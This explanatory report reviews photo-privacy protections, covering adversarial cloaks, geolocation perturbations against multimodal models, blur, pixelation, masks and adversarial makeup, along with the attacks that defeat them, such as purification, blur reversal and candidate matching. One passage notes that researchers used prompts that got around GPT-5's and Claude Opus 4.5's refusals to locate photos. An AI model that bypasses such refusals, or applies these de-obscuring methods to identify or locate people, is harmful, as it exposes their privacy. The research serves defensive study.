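Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight protection tools on 100 celebrity portraits, four against software that edits portraits and four against software that turns a portrait into a video of the person talking. Of the four in the video tests, only Silencer-I is made specifically to protect against such software, and the other three are general-purpose. The researchers compressed each protected picture at a common JPEG quality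 setting (75), halved its width and height, and gave it to the software. They then compared the output with what the software made from the unprotected portrait, using a scale (SSIM) on which 1 means that the protection made no difference.

| Tool | Tested against | Before processing | After processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-RAP | Editing | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
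| Anti-Forgery | Editing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| FaceShield | Editing | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Silencer-I | Talking videos | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| AdvDM(−) | Talking videos | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking videos | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mist | Talking videos | 0.53 | 0.65 |

DF-RAP's result is the most worrying, because it was designed to survive compression by social networks. It withstood compression alone fairly well but lost most of its effect when the image was then resized. The other results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that such tools "struggle to withstand" ordinary processing suggests. FaceLock still changed the output a lot after processing, while Anti-Forgery and FaceShield had not changed it much even before processing.

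*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four protections against personalised generation, in which somebody trains an image generator on a few photos of a person and then makes new pictures of them. The conditions favoured the protector, who knew both the generator and the text prompt used in training. With unprotected photos of one person, 13 percent of the generated portraits had no detectable face. Three of the protections raised this to between 87 and 100 percent, but it fell to between 13 and 30 percent after the researchers applied simple smoothing filters to the protected photos. The fourth protection hardly worked even without filtering.

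These figures come from 30 portraits per test, nearly all of the same person, though one of the protections failed in the same way for a second person. Photos protected with a tool called Anti-DreamBooth kept some protection after filtering. The portraits generated from them resembled the person less than those generated from unprotected photos (0.31 versus 0.44 on a similarity scale).

The stronger form of purification uses a generative model to rebuild the picture. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) tested this on its own protection against personalised generation. The similarity between the generated faces and the real person was 0.498 without protection, 0.220 with it, and 0.375 after purification, so purification undid a little over half of the effect. *DP^2-VL* (2026) protects private photo collections from adversaries who train a multimodal model to identify the people in them and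 their affiliations. Part of its protection survived JPEG compression, but purification weakened it more. Heavier purification gave the adversary little further benefit, possibly because it also damaged the clues in the photos.

In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), regenerating a picture with a large image model removed most of the protection from every tool tested, including the paper's new tool, which had withstood light processing better than its rivals. The paper also describes the same problem with future models that arises in face recognition. Its perturbations target an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A newer version, SDXL, replaces all the main parts, so the perturbations no longer act on the features they were computed for.

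Some designers report that their protections survive image processing, in tests they chose themselves. *RotGuard* (2026), another protection against personalised generation, reports that its effect persists after strong JPEG compression, noise, blur and one kind of purification, and that some of these increase it. In face recognition, Yahn and colleagues report that FaceCloak's perturbations withstand compression, blur, noise and changes of brightness and contrast, though how well depends on the recogniser and the kind of processing.

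### LightShed and protected art

Artists use similar perturbations against AI companies that train image generators on their work. Glaze is meant to stop a generator from learning an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to make it learn false associations, such as linking the word "dog" to cat features. Together, the two tools have been downloaded nearly nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

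In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program on protected examples they had generated with the public tools. The program detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade-treated pictures and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. It could also remove the perturbations, and a single version recognised pictures from several tools. LightShed does not deal with faces, but it exploits the same weakness as the adapted recognisers of 2021, which is that anyone who can download a tool can learn what its output looks like.

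*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examines why software finds such faint patterns so easily. Glaze and Nightshade add perturbations that are regular rather than random-looking and that closely follow the picture's content, so a detector has something consistent to learn. Treating a picture with one tool after the other made the protection easier to detect.

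Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, told the University of Cambridge that the team sees the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Such defenses could benefit artists' future pictures but can't do much for those that AI companies have already collected.

### Why faint changes disappear

Compression saves space by discarding details that people are unlikely to miss, and an invisible perturbation consists of such details. Sun and colleagues say this is why ordinary processing is so damaging to the protection.

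JPEG compression can erase part of a cloak by rounding. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With the standard settings at quality 75, the step for the finest brightness pattern is 50. If a cloak changes each pixel in a smooth patch of skin by at most 2 brightness levels, it can give that pattern a strength of at most about 13, which rounds to zero, so this part of the cloak is lost. With changes of up to 8 levels, the strength can reach about 53, which rounds to 50, so this part survives.

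The coarsest patterns have much smaller rounding steps, of about 5 to 8, so even a weak change can survive if it is spread smoothly over the block. Making a cloak stronger or coarser can therefore make it more durable, but also makes it easier to see. LowKey's designers accepted this greater visibility when they optimised their cloaks to survive blurring, and Zhang and colleagues describe several later cloaks that move the signal into patterns that compression preserves. Martin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in art protection, where Mist withstands some kinds of processing better than Glaze but leaves more noticeable marks.

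*Location Matters* (2026) reports an extreme case of compression removing protection. Its protection against personalised generation was the least conspicuous of those it compared. With the protected photos, 89 percent of generated pictures had no detectable face, but after JPEG compression at quality 85, which is fairly mild, the share fell to 3 percent. With another setting of the same tool, it fell from 100 percent to 2 percent. Even a perfect result on an untouched file is therefore very weak evidence that the protection will work on the picture people download.

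Visible changes are not necessarily durable either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the tools they tested left stripes or semi-transparent marks on photos, yet the smoothing filters still removed most of the protection. Natural-looking edits, such as digital makeup, depend less on fine noise, but a new recogniser may still defeat them.

### Software that interprets the whole scene

Location is the best-studied thing that multimodal models can still infer from a cloaked photo. A model may identify the continent from the plants, the country from the buildings and the neighbourhood from a street sign.

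Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, tried to perturb only the location clues. Their program asks a multimodal model to describe the photo without mentioning anything that reveals the place. It then uses CLIP, which gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings, to estimate the location part of the photo's embedding as

z_geo ≈ f(x) − g(T)

where f(x) is the embedding of the photo and g(T) that of the description. The program changes the photo so that its embedding becomes less like z_geo and more like the description. It also works on individual regions that contain clues, such as a tower, because a perturbation computed on a small copy loses much of its effect when it is enlarged to fit a big photo.

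Protection that changes no pixel value by more than 8 brightness steps reduced the share of street photos that GPT-4o placed within 25 km of the right spot from 17.7 to 2.9 percent. Random noise within the same limit reduced it only to 16.1 percent. The protection was less effective against Gemini 2.5, whose share fell from 21.9 to 13.0 percent.

*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReasonBreak, which tries to break the chain of inferences. It divides the photo into up to 64 blocks and perturbs each one to hide its clues, such as a style of architecture. The hope is that an early mistake will lead to later ones. Averaged over seven models, ReasonBreak removed 33.8 percent of the correct answers about the neighbourhood and left about two-thirds intact, while the best earlier method removed 19.4 percent. With GPT-5, it removed 32.9 percent of the correct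 answers about the neighbourhood but only 8.0 percent of those about the state. With three of the other models, it hid the state better than the neighbourhood.

These figures are for changes of up to 16 brightness steps. With a limit of 8, protection was weaker against most of the models. Liu and colleagues chose the lower limit for GeoShield because they think changes of 16 steps reduce image quality substantially and that users would not accept this.

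In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both tools and a new method of their own on everyday photos with people in them. The table shows how often three of the five models they tested placed a photo within 1 km and within 25 km of its correct location.

| Model | No protection | GeoShield | ReasonBreak | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19% / 59% | 10% / 48% | 10% / 43% | 2% / 33% |
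| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% / 57% | 17% / 51% | 10% / 40% | 2% / 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% / 61% | 15% / 56% | 7% / 52% | 3% / 46% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often refuse to say where a photo was taken, but Wang and colleagues used prompts that got around these refusals, so the woman can't rely on the models to refuse either.

The newer models can't be the whole explanation for GeoShield's weak results, because the two teams also got different results with the same model, GPT-4.1, on street photos. GeoShield reduced the model's accuracy within 25 km from 23.2 to 3.6 percent in Liu and colleagues' test, but only from 24.2 to 16.2 percent in Wang and colleagues' test. The difference may come from the size of the photos, the prompts or the way each team ran GeoShield. The original figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how well it will protect a user's own photos, and they are even less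 reliable now that all the models in the table have successors.

The new method alters the compressed representation from which a diffusion model rebuilds the photo, instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. A model that links photos to GPS coordinates guides the changes. Three experts rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the original, and rated the other tools lower. Three raters are very few, but the examples also show noticeable noise from the other tools, especially in the background. The new method is slower, taking about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

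Resizing and JPEG compression did not weaken the new method. The effect of purification was less clear. On a subset of the photos, GPT-5 located 57 percent of the originals to within 25 km, compared with 20 percent of the protected photos before purification and 23 percent after. But purification reduced its average error on the protected photos from 194 to 50 km. Purification can also hurt the adversary, since it lowered GPT-5's accuracy on unprotected photos to 30 percent.

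Even with the best of these methods, a third to nearly half of the photos in the table still revealed the right city or its surroundings. The methods also do almost nothing to hide the country. For that, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing houses, trees and plants with generated content, but this change is visible.

Text in the picture is another weak point. All seven models in ReasonBreak's tests still located two of the protected photos correctly, and both photos contained prominent text that named the place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not design the tool to stop a model from reading text, and they expect this would probably require visible changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem is harder with AI agents, which can combine weak clues from a picture with memory and web searches. If the café's name is readable on the sign behind the woman, an agent can look it up, so she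 would have to cover or replace the sign.

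## Hiding content from people with blur, pixelation and masks

The woman has to visibly change the photo to hide the café's sign, the number plate or the man at the next table from people. Most photo editors offer blur, pixelation and solid masks, which differ mainly in how much of the original they leave in the picture.

### What each filter leaves behind

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, so the nearest neighbours count most. The width of the curve, σ (sigma), sets the strength of the blur. Some programs ask instead for a radius or for the size of the square of neighbours to average. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for hiding faces, uses a square of 51 by 51 pixels by default. The formula in OpenCV, a widely used image library, converts that size to a σ of 8 pixels.

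Blur weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. If light and dark stripes repeat every P pixels, the share of their contrast that survives is

exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

A Gaussian blur with a σ of 8 pixels preserves 29 percent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, but only 0.7 percent in stripes that repeat every 16 pixels. On a face 160 pixels wide, an eye is roughly 32 pixels wide, so the eyes remain as soft dark areas while the eyelids and lashes disappear.

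The amount of detail that pixelation removes depends on the size of the blocks. If a face is 160 pixels square and the blocks are 16 by 16 pixels, the toolbox's default, the face has 10 rows of 10 blocks. The program gives all 256 pixels in each block their average colour, so 100 average colours replace the original 25,600 pixel values.

A solid mask can be adjusted in size and shape but not in strength. If it is fully opaque, none of the original image remains underneath.

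### Why strength depends on the size of the face

A filter setting that hides one face may hardly affect another. The table shows the same two filters applied to faces of three sizes. The last column is for patterns that repeat five times across the face, so each repeat is about as wide as an eye.

| Width of face | 16-pixel blocks across | Colour averages left | Contrast left after blur (σ = 8) |
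| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 pixels | 3 | 9 | Almost none |
| 160 pixels | 10 | 100 | 29% |
| 800 pixels | 50 | 2,500 | 95% |

A face in a phone portrait can easily be 800 pixels wide, and the default settings barely obscure it at that size. It is safer to decide how many blocks the face should have and calculate the block size from that. For 8 blocks across, a face 160 pixels wide needs 20-pixel blocks, and one 800 pixels wide needs 100-pixel blocks. Blur has to grow in the same proportion, so a σ of 8 on the smaller face corresponds to 40 on the larger one. According to *Privacy Blur*, the team that blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of training photos, set the blur radius to a tenth of the face's diagonal.

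Pixelation can make faces harder to recognise than blur does, even when both remove the same detail, because it adds block edges that are not part of the face. In *Spatial Content and Spatial Quantisation Effects in Face Recognition* (1994), participants learned six faces and then saw them for a tenth of a second at a time, with 11, 21 or 42 pixels across the face. Their accuracy fell faster with pixelation than with blur. But a viewer with more time can soften the block edges by squinting or shrinking the picture, so this advantage is not very dependable.

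### Viewers who know the person

People are good at recognising familiar faces in poor pictures, and can sometimes do so even when a filter has been used to hide the face. Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, showed people famous faces from television in short moving clips and still pictures, pixelated in one experiment and blurred in the other. Participants still recognised some of the faces, and did better when the faces moved.

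*Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) reports that participants in the pixelation experiment identified 78 percent of the famous people at 20 blocks across the face and 55 percent at 10, the number in the example above. They recognised at least 35 percent even when the picture was still and badly degraded.

Movement probably helps recognition because people have characteristic ways of moving, and because each block in a pixelated video averages a slightly different part of a moving face in every frame. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov describe earlier work that combined such changes to reconstruct pixelated videos well enough for people to identify objects in them (*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, 2016). A filter just strong enough for a photo may therefore be too weak for a video.

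Demanet and colleagues also ran their own test, with still head-and-shoulders pictures of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people. They pixelated the face only, the face and hair, or the whole person, with 8, 14 or 20 blocks across the face. Thirty-six participants saw each picture for three seconds and had to give a name or something equally specific, such as a role the actor had played. Overall, they identified 55.4 percent of the celebrities they knew and wrongly put a name to 7.8 percent of the strangers.

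When the pixelation covered only the face, participants recognised at least 45 percent of the celebrities, however large the blocks were. With 20 blocks across the face, hiding the hair and shoulders made no measurable difference. With 8 blocks, hiding the hair made recognition significantly harder, and hiding the shoulders made it harder still. Viewers seem to rely more on hair and clothes as the face gets less clear. No combination prevented recognition completely, so Demanet and colleagues advise the media to obscure the whole person heavily.

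These pictures may even have made the filters seem more effective than they are. They had plain white backgrounds and did not show the whole body, and clothes probably help people recognize a friend more than a celebrity. *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) tested this last point by showing 31 students pixelated pictures of 10 celebrities and 10 fellow students. The masking worked about equally well for both groups. The strongest pixelation did not fully prevent recognition, although the strongest voice disguise did. Fellow students may not be familiar enough to show a difference, and the result is weak evidence about whether a sister or husband would recognize someone.

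Blurring a face can hide a person even from friends, but not reliably. *Effectiveness and Users’ Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology* (Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that blurred people's faces for chosen viewers on a social network. In its evaluation, users failed to recognise their friends in 82.7 percent of the blurred photos. They still recognised them in about one photo in six, which is too many for someone with a serious reason to hide.

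### Viewers who do not know the person

A stranger usually can't name anyone in a photo, filtered or not, so the practical danger is a stranger who has other photos to compare it with. Li and colleagues tested such comparisons in two online experiments. Participants, who knew none of the people pictured, saw a group photo with an arrow pointing at one person and tried to find that person among three identity photos of similar-looking people. They could also answer "none of the above", which was correct in about a fifth of the trials.

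In the smaller experiment, Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues' *Effectiveness and Users’ Experience of Face Blurring as a Privacy Protection* (2017), 47 participants each saw one unaltered photo and one with a blurred face. When the identity photos included the person in the photo, participants chose correctly 76 percent of the time without the blur and 69 percent with it, not a significant difference. When that person was missing from the identity photos, participants noticed this for 69 percent of the unaltered photos but only 24 percent of the blurred ones.

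The last figure is worrying because most viewers picked somebody who was not in the photo, but it comes from only about ten trials. The larger experiment does not support it, since participants who saw a blurred face were relatively good at noticing that the right person was missing.

The larger experiment had 271 participants and 14 versions of each photo. The table shows how often participants answered correctly for four of the eight methods. With unaltered photos, they were right 77 percent of the time.

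| Method | Face only | Whole body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixelation | 72% | 67% |
| Blur | 64% | 67% |
| Solid silhouette | 45% | 40% |
| Solid box | 41% | 20% |

Guessing among four possible answers would be right about 25 percent of the time, so a solid box over the whole body left viewers with no useful information. When the box covered only the face, they could still compare hair, clothes and build. A silhouette over the body hid much less than a box because it shows the person's outline. Blurring the whole body worked no better than blurring the face.

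These rates are not comparable with those for celebrities, because matching a photo to one of three candidates is much easier than naming somebody from memory. Li and colleagues' viewers are more like a coworker who already knows which four people went on a trip. The same blur could work well against a newspaper reader who has no candidates in mind for a blurred passer-by.

### Does a filter that stops people also stop machines?

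Zhao and colleagues assumed that a change strong enough to hide content from people tends to hide it from software too. For blur and pixelation, McPherson and colleagues had already made this doubtful in 2016. They obscured photos of known people and trained a neural network to name the people in them, without trying to restore the faces. Then they tested the network on other photos of the same people, obscured with the same filter.

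One test measured how well a neural network could identify 530 celebrities in 224-by-224-pixel photos pixelated in 16-pixel blocks. The network identified 57.56 percent of the photos correctly, compared with 75.49 percent for unaltered photos and 0.19 percent for random guessing. Its top five guesses included the right name for 72 percent of the pixelated photos.

In another test, the researchers blurred photos of 40 people with YouTube's tool for hiding faces. They could not identify any of the blurred faces by eye, but the network correctly identified 57.75 percent of them. When they instead pixelated photos of the same 40 people, the largest blocks left only about 6 by 7 colour averages per photo. The network was still right 96.25 percent of the time, about as often as with unaltered photos.

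The tests favoured the adversary in some ways. The network only had to choose among people it had seen in training, and the researchers knew which filter had produced the pictures. The 40 people had ten photos each, all from one research collection, so the photos were probably more alike than everyday photos. But the networks were simple even for their time, and McPherson and colleagues expected more accurate ones to do better. A social media company could easily meet the main conditions, since it has labelled photos of its users and can apply any common filter to them.

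A recogniser that nobody has adapted may do much worse. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) tested ArcFace, a standard recogniser, on pictures pixelated and mixed with random noise. The database held ordinary photos of the same people. ArcFace put the right person first in 89 percent of searches with unprotected greyscale pictures, and in far fewer at every setting of the protection. Some of this drop may be due to the noise, so the result does not show how well pixelation works alone.

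The two results are compatible because pixelation can hinder a ready-made recogniser but fail against one trained on pixelated faces. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both kinds of attack in its software for testing face protection, and still describes blur and pixelation as vulnerable to machine learning.

Other evidence that blur fails is weaker than it looks. In *Protecting Multimedia Privacy from Both Humans and AI*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) degraded a photo of Mark Zuckerberg until they judged it hard for people to recognise. The face recogniser FaceNet still identified him with 76 percent confidence. However, this was a single photo of a very famous man, and the researchers had added random noise to it, whereas blur averages neighbouring pixels.

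### Reversing a blur

An adversary can also try to undo the filter. In experiments for *Privacy Blur*, a program searched for a picture x* that would look like the published one if somebody blurred it in the same way:

x* = argmin over x of ‖y − G(x, p)‖

Here y is the published picture, G is the filter and p is its settings. The program starts from random noise. It then applies the filter, measures the difference between the result and y, and adjusts the pixels to reduce that difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times.

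Blur can be reversed because it spreads information out without destroying it. With exact numbers, two different originals always give two different blurred pictures, but real image files round each pixel to a whole brightness step, which erases the weakest patterns. With a σ of 8 pixels, stripes 100 steps above and below the average shrink to about 29 steps if they repeat every 32 pixels, which is easy to amplify again. If they repeat every 16 pixels, they shrink to less than one step and mostly disappear in the rounding. A stronger blur is harder to reverse because it shrinks more patterns to this level.

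The researchers measured success by having software read the characters before and after the attack.

| Filter | Number plates, before → after | House numbers, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker blur | 35% → 88% | 57% → 84% |
| Stronger blur | 26% → 60% | 30% → 55% |
| Pixelation, 4 by 4 blocks | 25% → 25% | 26% → 26% |

The low values among these figures are less impressive than they seem, because the plate reader got about 22 percent of the characters right even when the whole plate was a single colour, and the equivalent for house numbers was about 20 percent. Pixelation therefore left very little to read. But each plate had only 16 blocks, and a typical user might choose much smaller blocks.

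The attack also assumes the adversary knows exactly which software and settings produced the blur and which area it covers. This is realistic for a public dataset that comes with its code, but less so for a photo from an unknown phone. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not measure whether restored faces could identify real people. They showed some restored faces but reported success rates only for numbers and letters.

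### Guessing what is under the blocks

Pixelation can't be reversed reliably because many different originals have the same block averages. The pixelated picture is itself one of them, since pixelating it again changes nothing. A generative model could fill in a sharp, believable face, but many other faces would fit equally well, and the one it produces might look like someone who wasn't in the original picture.

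An adversary with a short list of candidates can pixelate each one and see which result best matches the pixelated image, without restoring anything. McPherson and colleagues did much the same with 530 celebrities, and the method works even better for characters because there are so few of them. A license plate with seven letters or digits has 36⁷ possible combinations, or about 78 billion. But if each block lies within a single character, the adversary can test the characters separately, which takes only 7 × 36 = 252 comparisons.

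In *Privacy Blur*, networks trained on obscured digits read 84 percent of handwritten digits pixelated to 16 blocks each and 51 percent of those pixelated to 4. With the messier house numbers, they read 55 and 24 percent. They did better with blurred digits, reading at least 96 percent of the handwritten ones and 72 percent of the house numbers.

A solid mask defeats both attacks, because the masked area looks the same whatever it covers. The woman should therefore paint over the number plate rather than blur or pixelate it. She also has to make sure the paint is opaque and part of the saved picture, since some file formats keep it as a separate layer that anyone can remove.

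A mask protects only what it covers, and a multimodal model can still interpret the rest. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers about original and obscured pictures. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.75 after blurring and 0.74 after masking. These scores don't measure how much private information survived, because two answers can be similar overall and differ on the one fact that matters. Obscuring reduced what the model revealed for most questions, but the model still revealed a fair amount about a few masked pictures.

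The model may also describe the hidden area as something it isn't. In one example from *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), blurring or masking some chickens near a fence led a model to report other animals, such as dogs or cows. If the woman masks the man at the next table, software might describe him wrongly, which protects him but could mislead someone who relies on the description.

### What obscuring costs the viewer

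The filters that protect best are mostly the ones people like least. In the larger experiment by Li and colleagues, participants rated their satisfaction with each photo from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.82 to unaltered photos, 4.20 to photos with a pixelated face, and 2.44 to photos with a box over the whole body. They liked face blurring about as much as no filter (4.71 against 4.76).

When asked which version they would use for their own photos, 15 percent of participants chose face blurring and 2 percent chose a solid mask over the face. Among the 81 people who had once held back a photo for privacy reasons and would now post it with a filter, 26 percent chose face blurring and still only 2 percent chose the mask. Even this group preferred blurring to the mask, although blurring hardly worked in the same experiment.

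Hasan, Hassan and colleagues (2018), in *Viewer Experience of Obscuring Scene Elements in Photos to Enhance Privacy*, also warn that blur and similar filters often make photos less useful and less attractive. The damage depends on what the filter covers. Most viewers of the café photo won't mind losing the plate number, but they would probably notice a black box the size of a man before anything else.

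Software that learns from pictures is much less sensitive to appearance. In *Privacy Blur*, an image classifier was right 75.9 percent of the time when trained on ordinary photos, 75.0 percent when the faces in the training photos were blurred, and 75.1 percent when they were covered with black boxes. Locating parts of the body was slightly harder with boxes than with blur, but both filters lowered the score by only about two points. *Privacy Blur* describes blur as the most useful filter overall, but such small differences hardly justify its weaker protection in a training set.

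### Choosing a filter without seeing it

People who are blind or visually impaired may share a photo without knowing that it shows something private. In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) asked 20 of them, aged 20 to 31, about pictures with ten kinds of sensitive content. The researchers described each picture aloud, for example one of a smiling person holding up an open passport. They explained the filters by comparing blur to a voice on a call with a poor signal, pixelation to a voice that keeps breaking up, and a mask to the beep that covers private details in a recording.

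Participants gave pixelation low ratings. They significantly preferred blur for five of the ten kinds of content, including nudity, medical conditions and identity documents. One participant said pixelation "might kill the aesthetic". No single filter was the favourite for every kind of content, and several people said their choice depended on the picture.

Participants then imagined sharing each picture with their preferred filter applied. They felt more comfortable sharing the filtered pictures than the originals, for every kind of content and every audience. Median comfort with showing strangers pictures that revealed somebody's identity rose from 2.5 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale, while for pictures of passports and payment cards it rose from 1 to 3.

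Some increase was likely because participants had just chosen the filter they liked best. They also rated the filters from descriptions, so their dislike of pixelation may partly come from its comparison to a breaking voice. A filter that people are comfortable with may also fail to protect them. For passports and payment cards, the median rating was 7 for blur and 2.5 for a mask, but software can recover printed numbers from a blur. A tool for these users should explain how secure each filter is, as well as what it looks like.

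### Why blur remains common

Blur has stayed popular because it takes a few seconds, works on any phone, and is familiar, which mattered to many of the photo editors in the *Imago Obscura* study. It also looks softer than a black box and still shows that a person or sign was there.

Another advantage of blur is that viewers can see somebody has hidden something. This matters in journalism and research, where readers need to know what an editor has changed. A disadvantage is that a blurred face can make people curious about who it is.

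The woman can get much of this look without the weakness by painting the private area in one opaque colour and then blurring the paint and its edges. The blur then mixes only the paint and the visible surroundings, so there is no hidden detail to restore. A neutral colour is safer than the average colour of the face, which would hint at the person's skin tone.

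## Editing or replacing content so that the picture still looks real

Editing tools can change a photo substantially and still leave it looking ordinary, whereas a black box over the man at the next table would spoil the café photo. Altering the woman's makeup or expression could make software misidentify her while her friends still recognise her. Hiding the man from people as well requires replacing his face or removing him from the picture.

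### Makeup computed to fool software

Eye shadow changes the pixels around the eyes far more than a cloak is normally allowed to, but it still looks natural. Cloaking tools that add makeup therefore drop the strict limit on pixel changes and instead require the change to look like makeup. They search for the makeup colours and shapes that most mislead a set of surrogate models.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers designed makeup with a virtual makeup app and a makeup artist then painted it onto a real face. The privacy tools that followed edit only the photo. Adv-Makeup (2021) adds only eye shadow. It blends the eye shadow with the surrounding skin and is trained to favour patterns that also work on recognisers it was not trained on.

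AMT-GAN (2022) copies a complete makeup style from a photo of another person. According to the summary in *Flux-Guard* (2026), *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) does this on a flattened map of the face's surface so that the makeup can follow the shape of the head.

*CLIP2Protect* (2023) lets the user describe the makeup in words, such as "big eyebrows with pink eyeshadows". It searches the internal codes of a face generator for a version of the face that CLIP matches to the description and that also fools the surrogates. The makeup sometimes has the wrong colour or is in the wrong place. *DiffAM* (2024) first trains a model to remove makeup, which produces matching pictures of faces with and without it. A second model learns from these pairs to apply a chosen style.

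### Changing the expression

Le and Woo (2026) object in *Machine Pareidolia* that computed makeup looks unnatural on many men and on people with darker skin. Their tool, MAP, changes the person's expression instead. In most of their tests, it made the person look surprised.

MAP has two aims, which it expresses as two errors to minimise. The first concerns identity. If x_o is the original photo, x_p the protected one and x_t a photo of a target person, the error is

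L_A = (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − cos(fᵢ(x_p), fᵢ(x_t))]

where f₁ to f_M are the surrogate models and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This is much the same goal as that of a cloak with a target. The second error concerns the expression:

L_E = 1 − cos(Δ_text, Δ_image)

Δ_text is the difference between CLIP's embeddings of "a photo of surprised face" and "a photo of face", and Δ_image is the difference between its embeddings of the edited and original photos. The error is zero when the edit shifts the image embedding in the same direction as adding "surprised" shifts the text embedding.

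The two aims can get in each other's way, because a step that makes the face more like the target's may also make it look less surprised. Le and Woo solve this by changing any step g that conflicts with the other aim:

g′ = g − min(0, g·e) e

Here e is a vector of length one in the direction that serves the other aim. Suppose the identity step g is (3, 1) and the expression improves in the direction (−1, 0). Then g·e is −3, and the new step is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). The program drops the part of the step that would undo the surprised expression and keeps the rest. It does the same with expression steps that conflict with the identity aim.

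Further terms limit the visible change and keep each point of the face in place relative to its neighbours. In one example without this last term, part of an eyebrow disappeared. Le and Woo used 200 photos to tune a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The tuned model can edit faces it was not tuned on.

Diffusion models learn from clean photos, so they tend to remove the adversarial changes that protect a face along with the noise, as in purification. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, first adjust the model to reproduce the original photo in fine detail, which also helps it keep more of the adversarial change. They then make small edits to the face without adding makeup or a particular expression. To keep the person recognisable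 to friends, they also preserve how the model relates parts of the face to each other. Dropping this constraint strengthened the protection but made the pictures look worse.

### How well the edits work

The table shows how often recognisers accepted the edited photo as the target person, averaged over four recognisers and two photo collections. FID compares the statistics of a set of edited photos with those of real ones, and lower is better.

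| Tool | What it changes | Accepted as the target | FID | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 4.6% | – | – |
| Adv-Makeup | Eye shadow | 14.7% | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup copied from a photo | 52.8% | 34.4 | 0.79 |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup described in words | 64.9% | 26.6 or 37.1 | 0.75 or 0.60 |
| *DiffAM* | Makeup copied from a photo | 77.9% | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Salar, Liu and colleagues | Small details of the face | 79.2% | 15.3 | 0.84 |
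| MAP | Expression | 88.5% | 24.2 | 0.88 |

Le and Woo report different quality scores for CLIP2Protect than Salar, Liu and colleagues do. But their protection rates for the older makeup tools agree to the last decimal, so those rates probably come from a common source rather than separate tests.

The quality scores are a poor guide to naturalness. Adv-Makeup has by far the best scores, mainly because it leaves most of the face unchanged. But *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* found that Adv-Makeup's eye shadow had sharp edges and that AMT-GAN's faces looked more natural. A hard edge beside an eye has little effect on a score for the whole picture, though a viewer would notice it immediately.

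The protection rates also don't quite measure what the woman needs, because a recogniser that accepts her photo as the target might accept it as her too, and this test does not count such cases. Le and Woo's search test is more relevant. They searched for 500 people in a database that also contained the four targets, and the target was the best match in 45 to 58 percent of searches, depending on the recogniser. In the rest, the best match may have been the right person or another stranger.

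The threshold in the main test was lenient, since it let about 1 in 100 pairs of different people pass as the same person. In a smaller test with one recogniser and one target, MAP succeeded 80.3 percent of the time at this setting and 60.5 percent when the recogniser let only 1 in 1,000 pairs pass. (A stricter threshold also makes it harder for the edited photo to match the woman, so the lower figure is not necessarily bad news for her.)

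The same smaller test suggests that the new surprised expression mainly disguises the adversarial changes and is not what fools the software. Without it, MAP succeeded more often, 85.0 percent of the time, but the pictures had a worse FID. Le and Woo see an advantage in placing the adversarial changes in medium and fine detail, where they blend in better than changes to broad areas of colour. But compression tends to erase fine detail, so makeup might be more durable.

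Using a real person as the target may also lead software to connect the photo with someone who was never at the café. Salar, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using an artificial target face while also pushing the photo away from the photographed person's own embedding. Their success rates on four recognisers were 85 to 90 percent, compared with 63 to 94 percent for CLIP2Protect. An artificial face might still resemble somebody in a database of billions, but no real person is deliberately chosen as the target.

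### Makeup and moods that nobody chose

Neither team tested whether friends recognise the edited faces. Le and Woo asked 25 people 25 questions each about which of several anonymised editing tools they would prefer for social networks. Participants chose MAP 35.7 percent of the time, and most wanted alterations of 20 percent or less.

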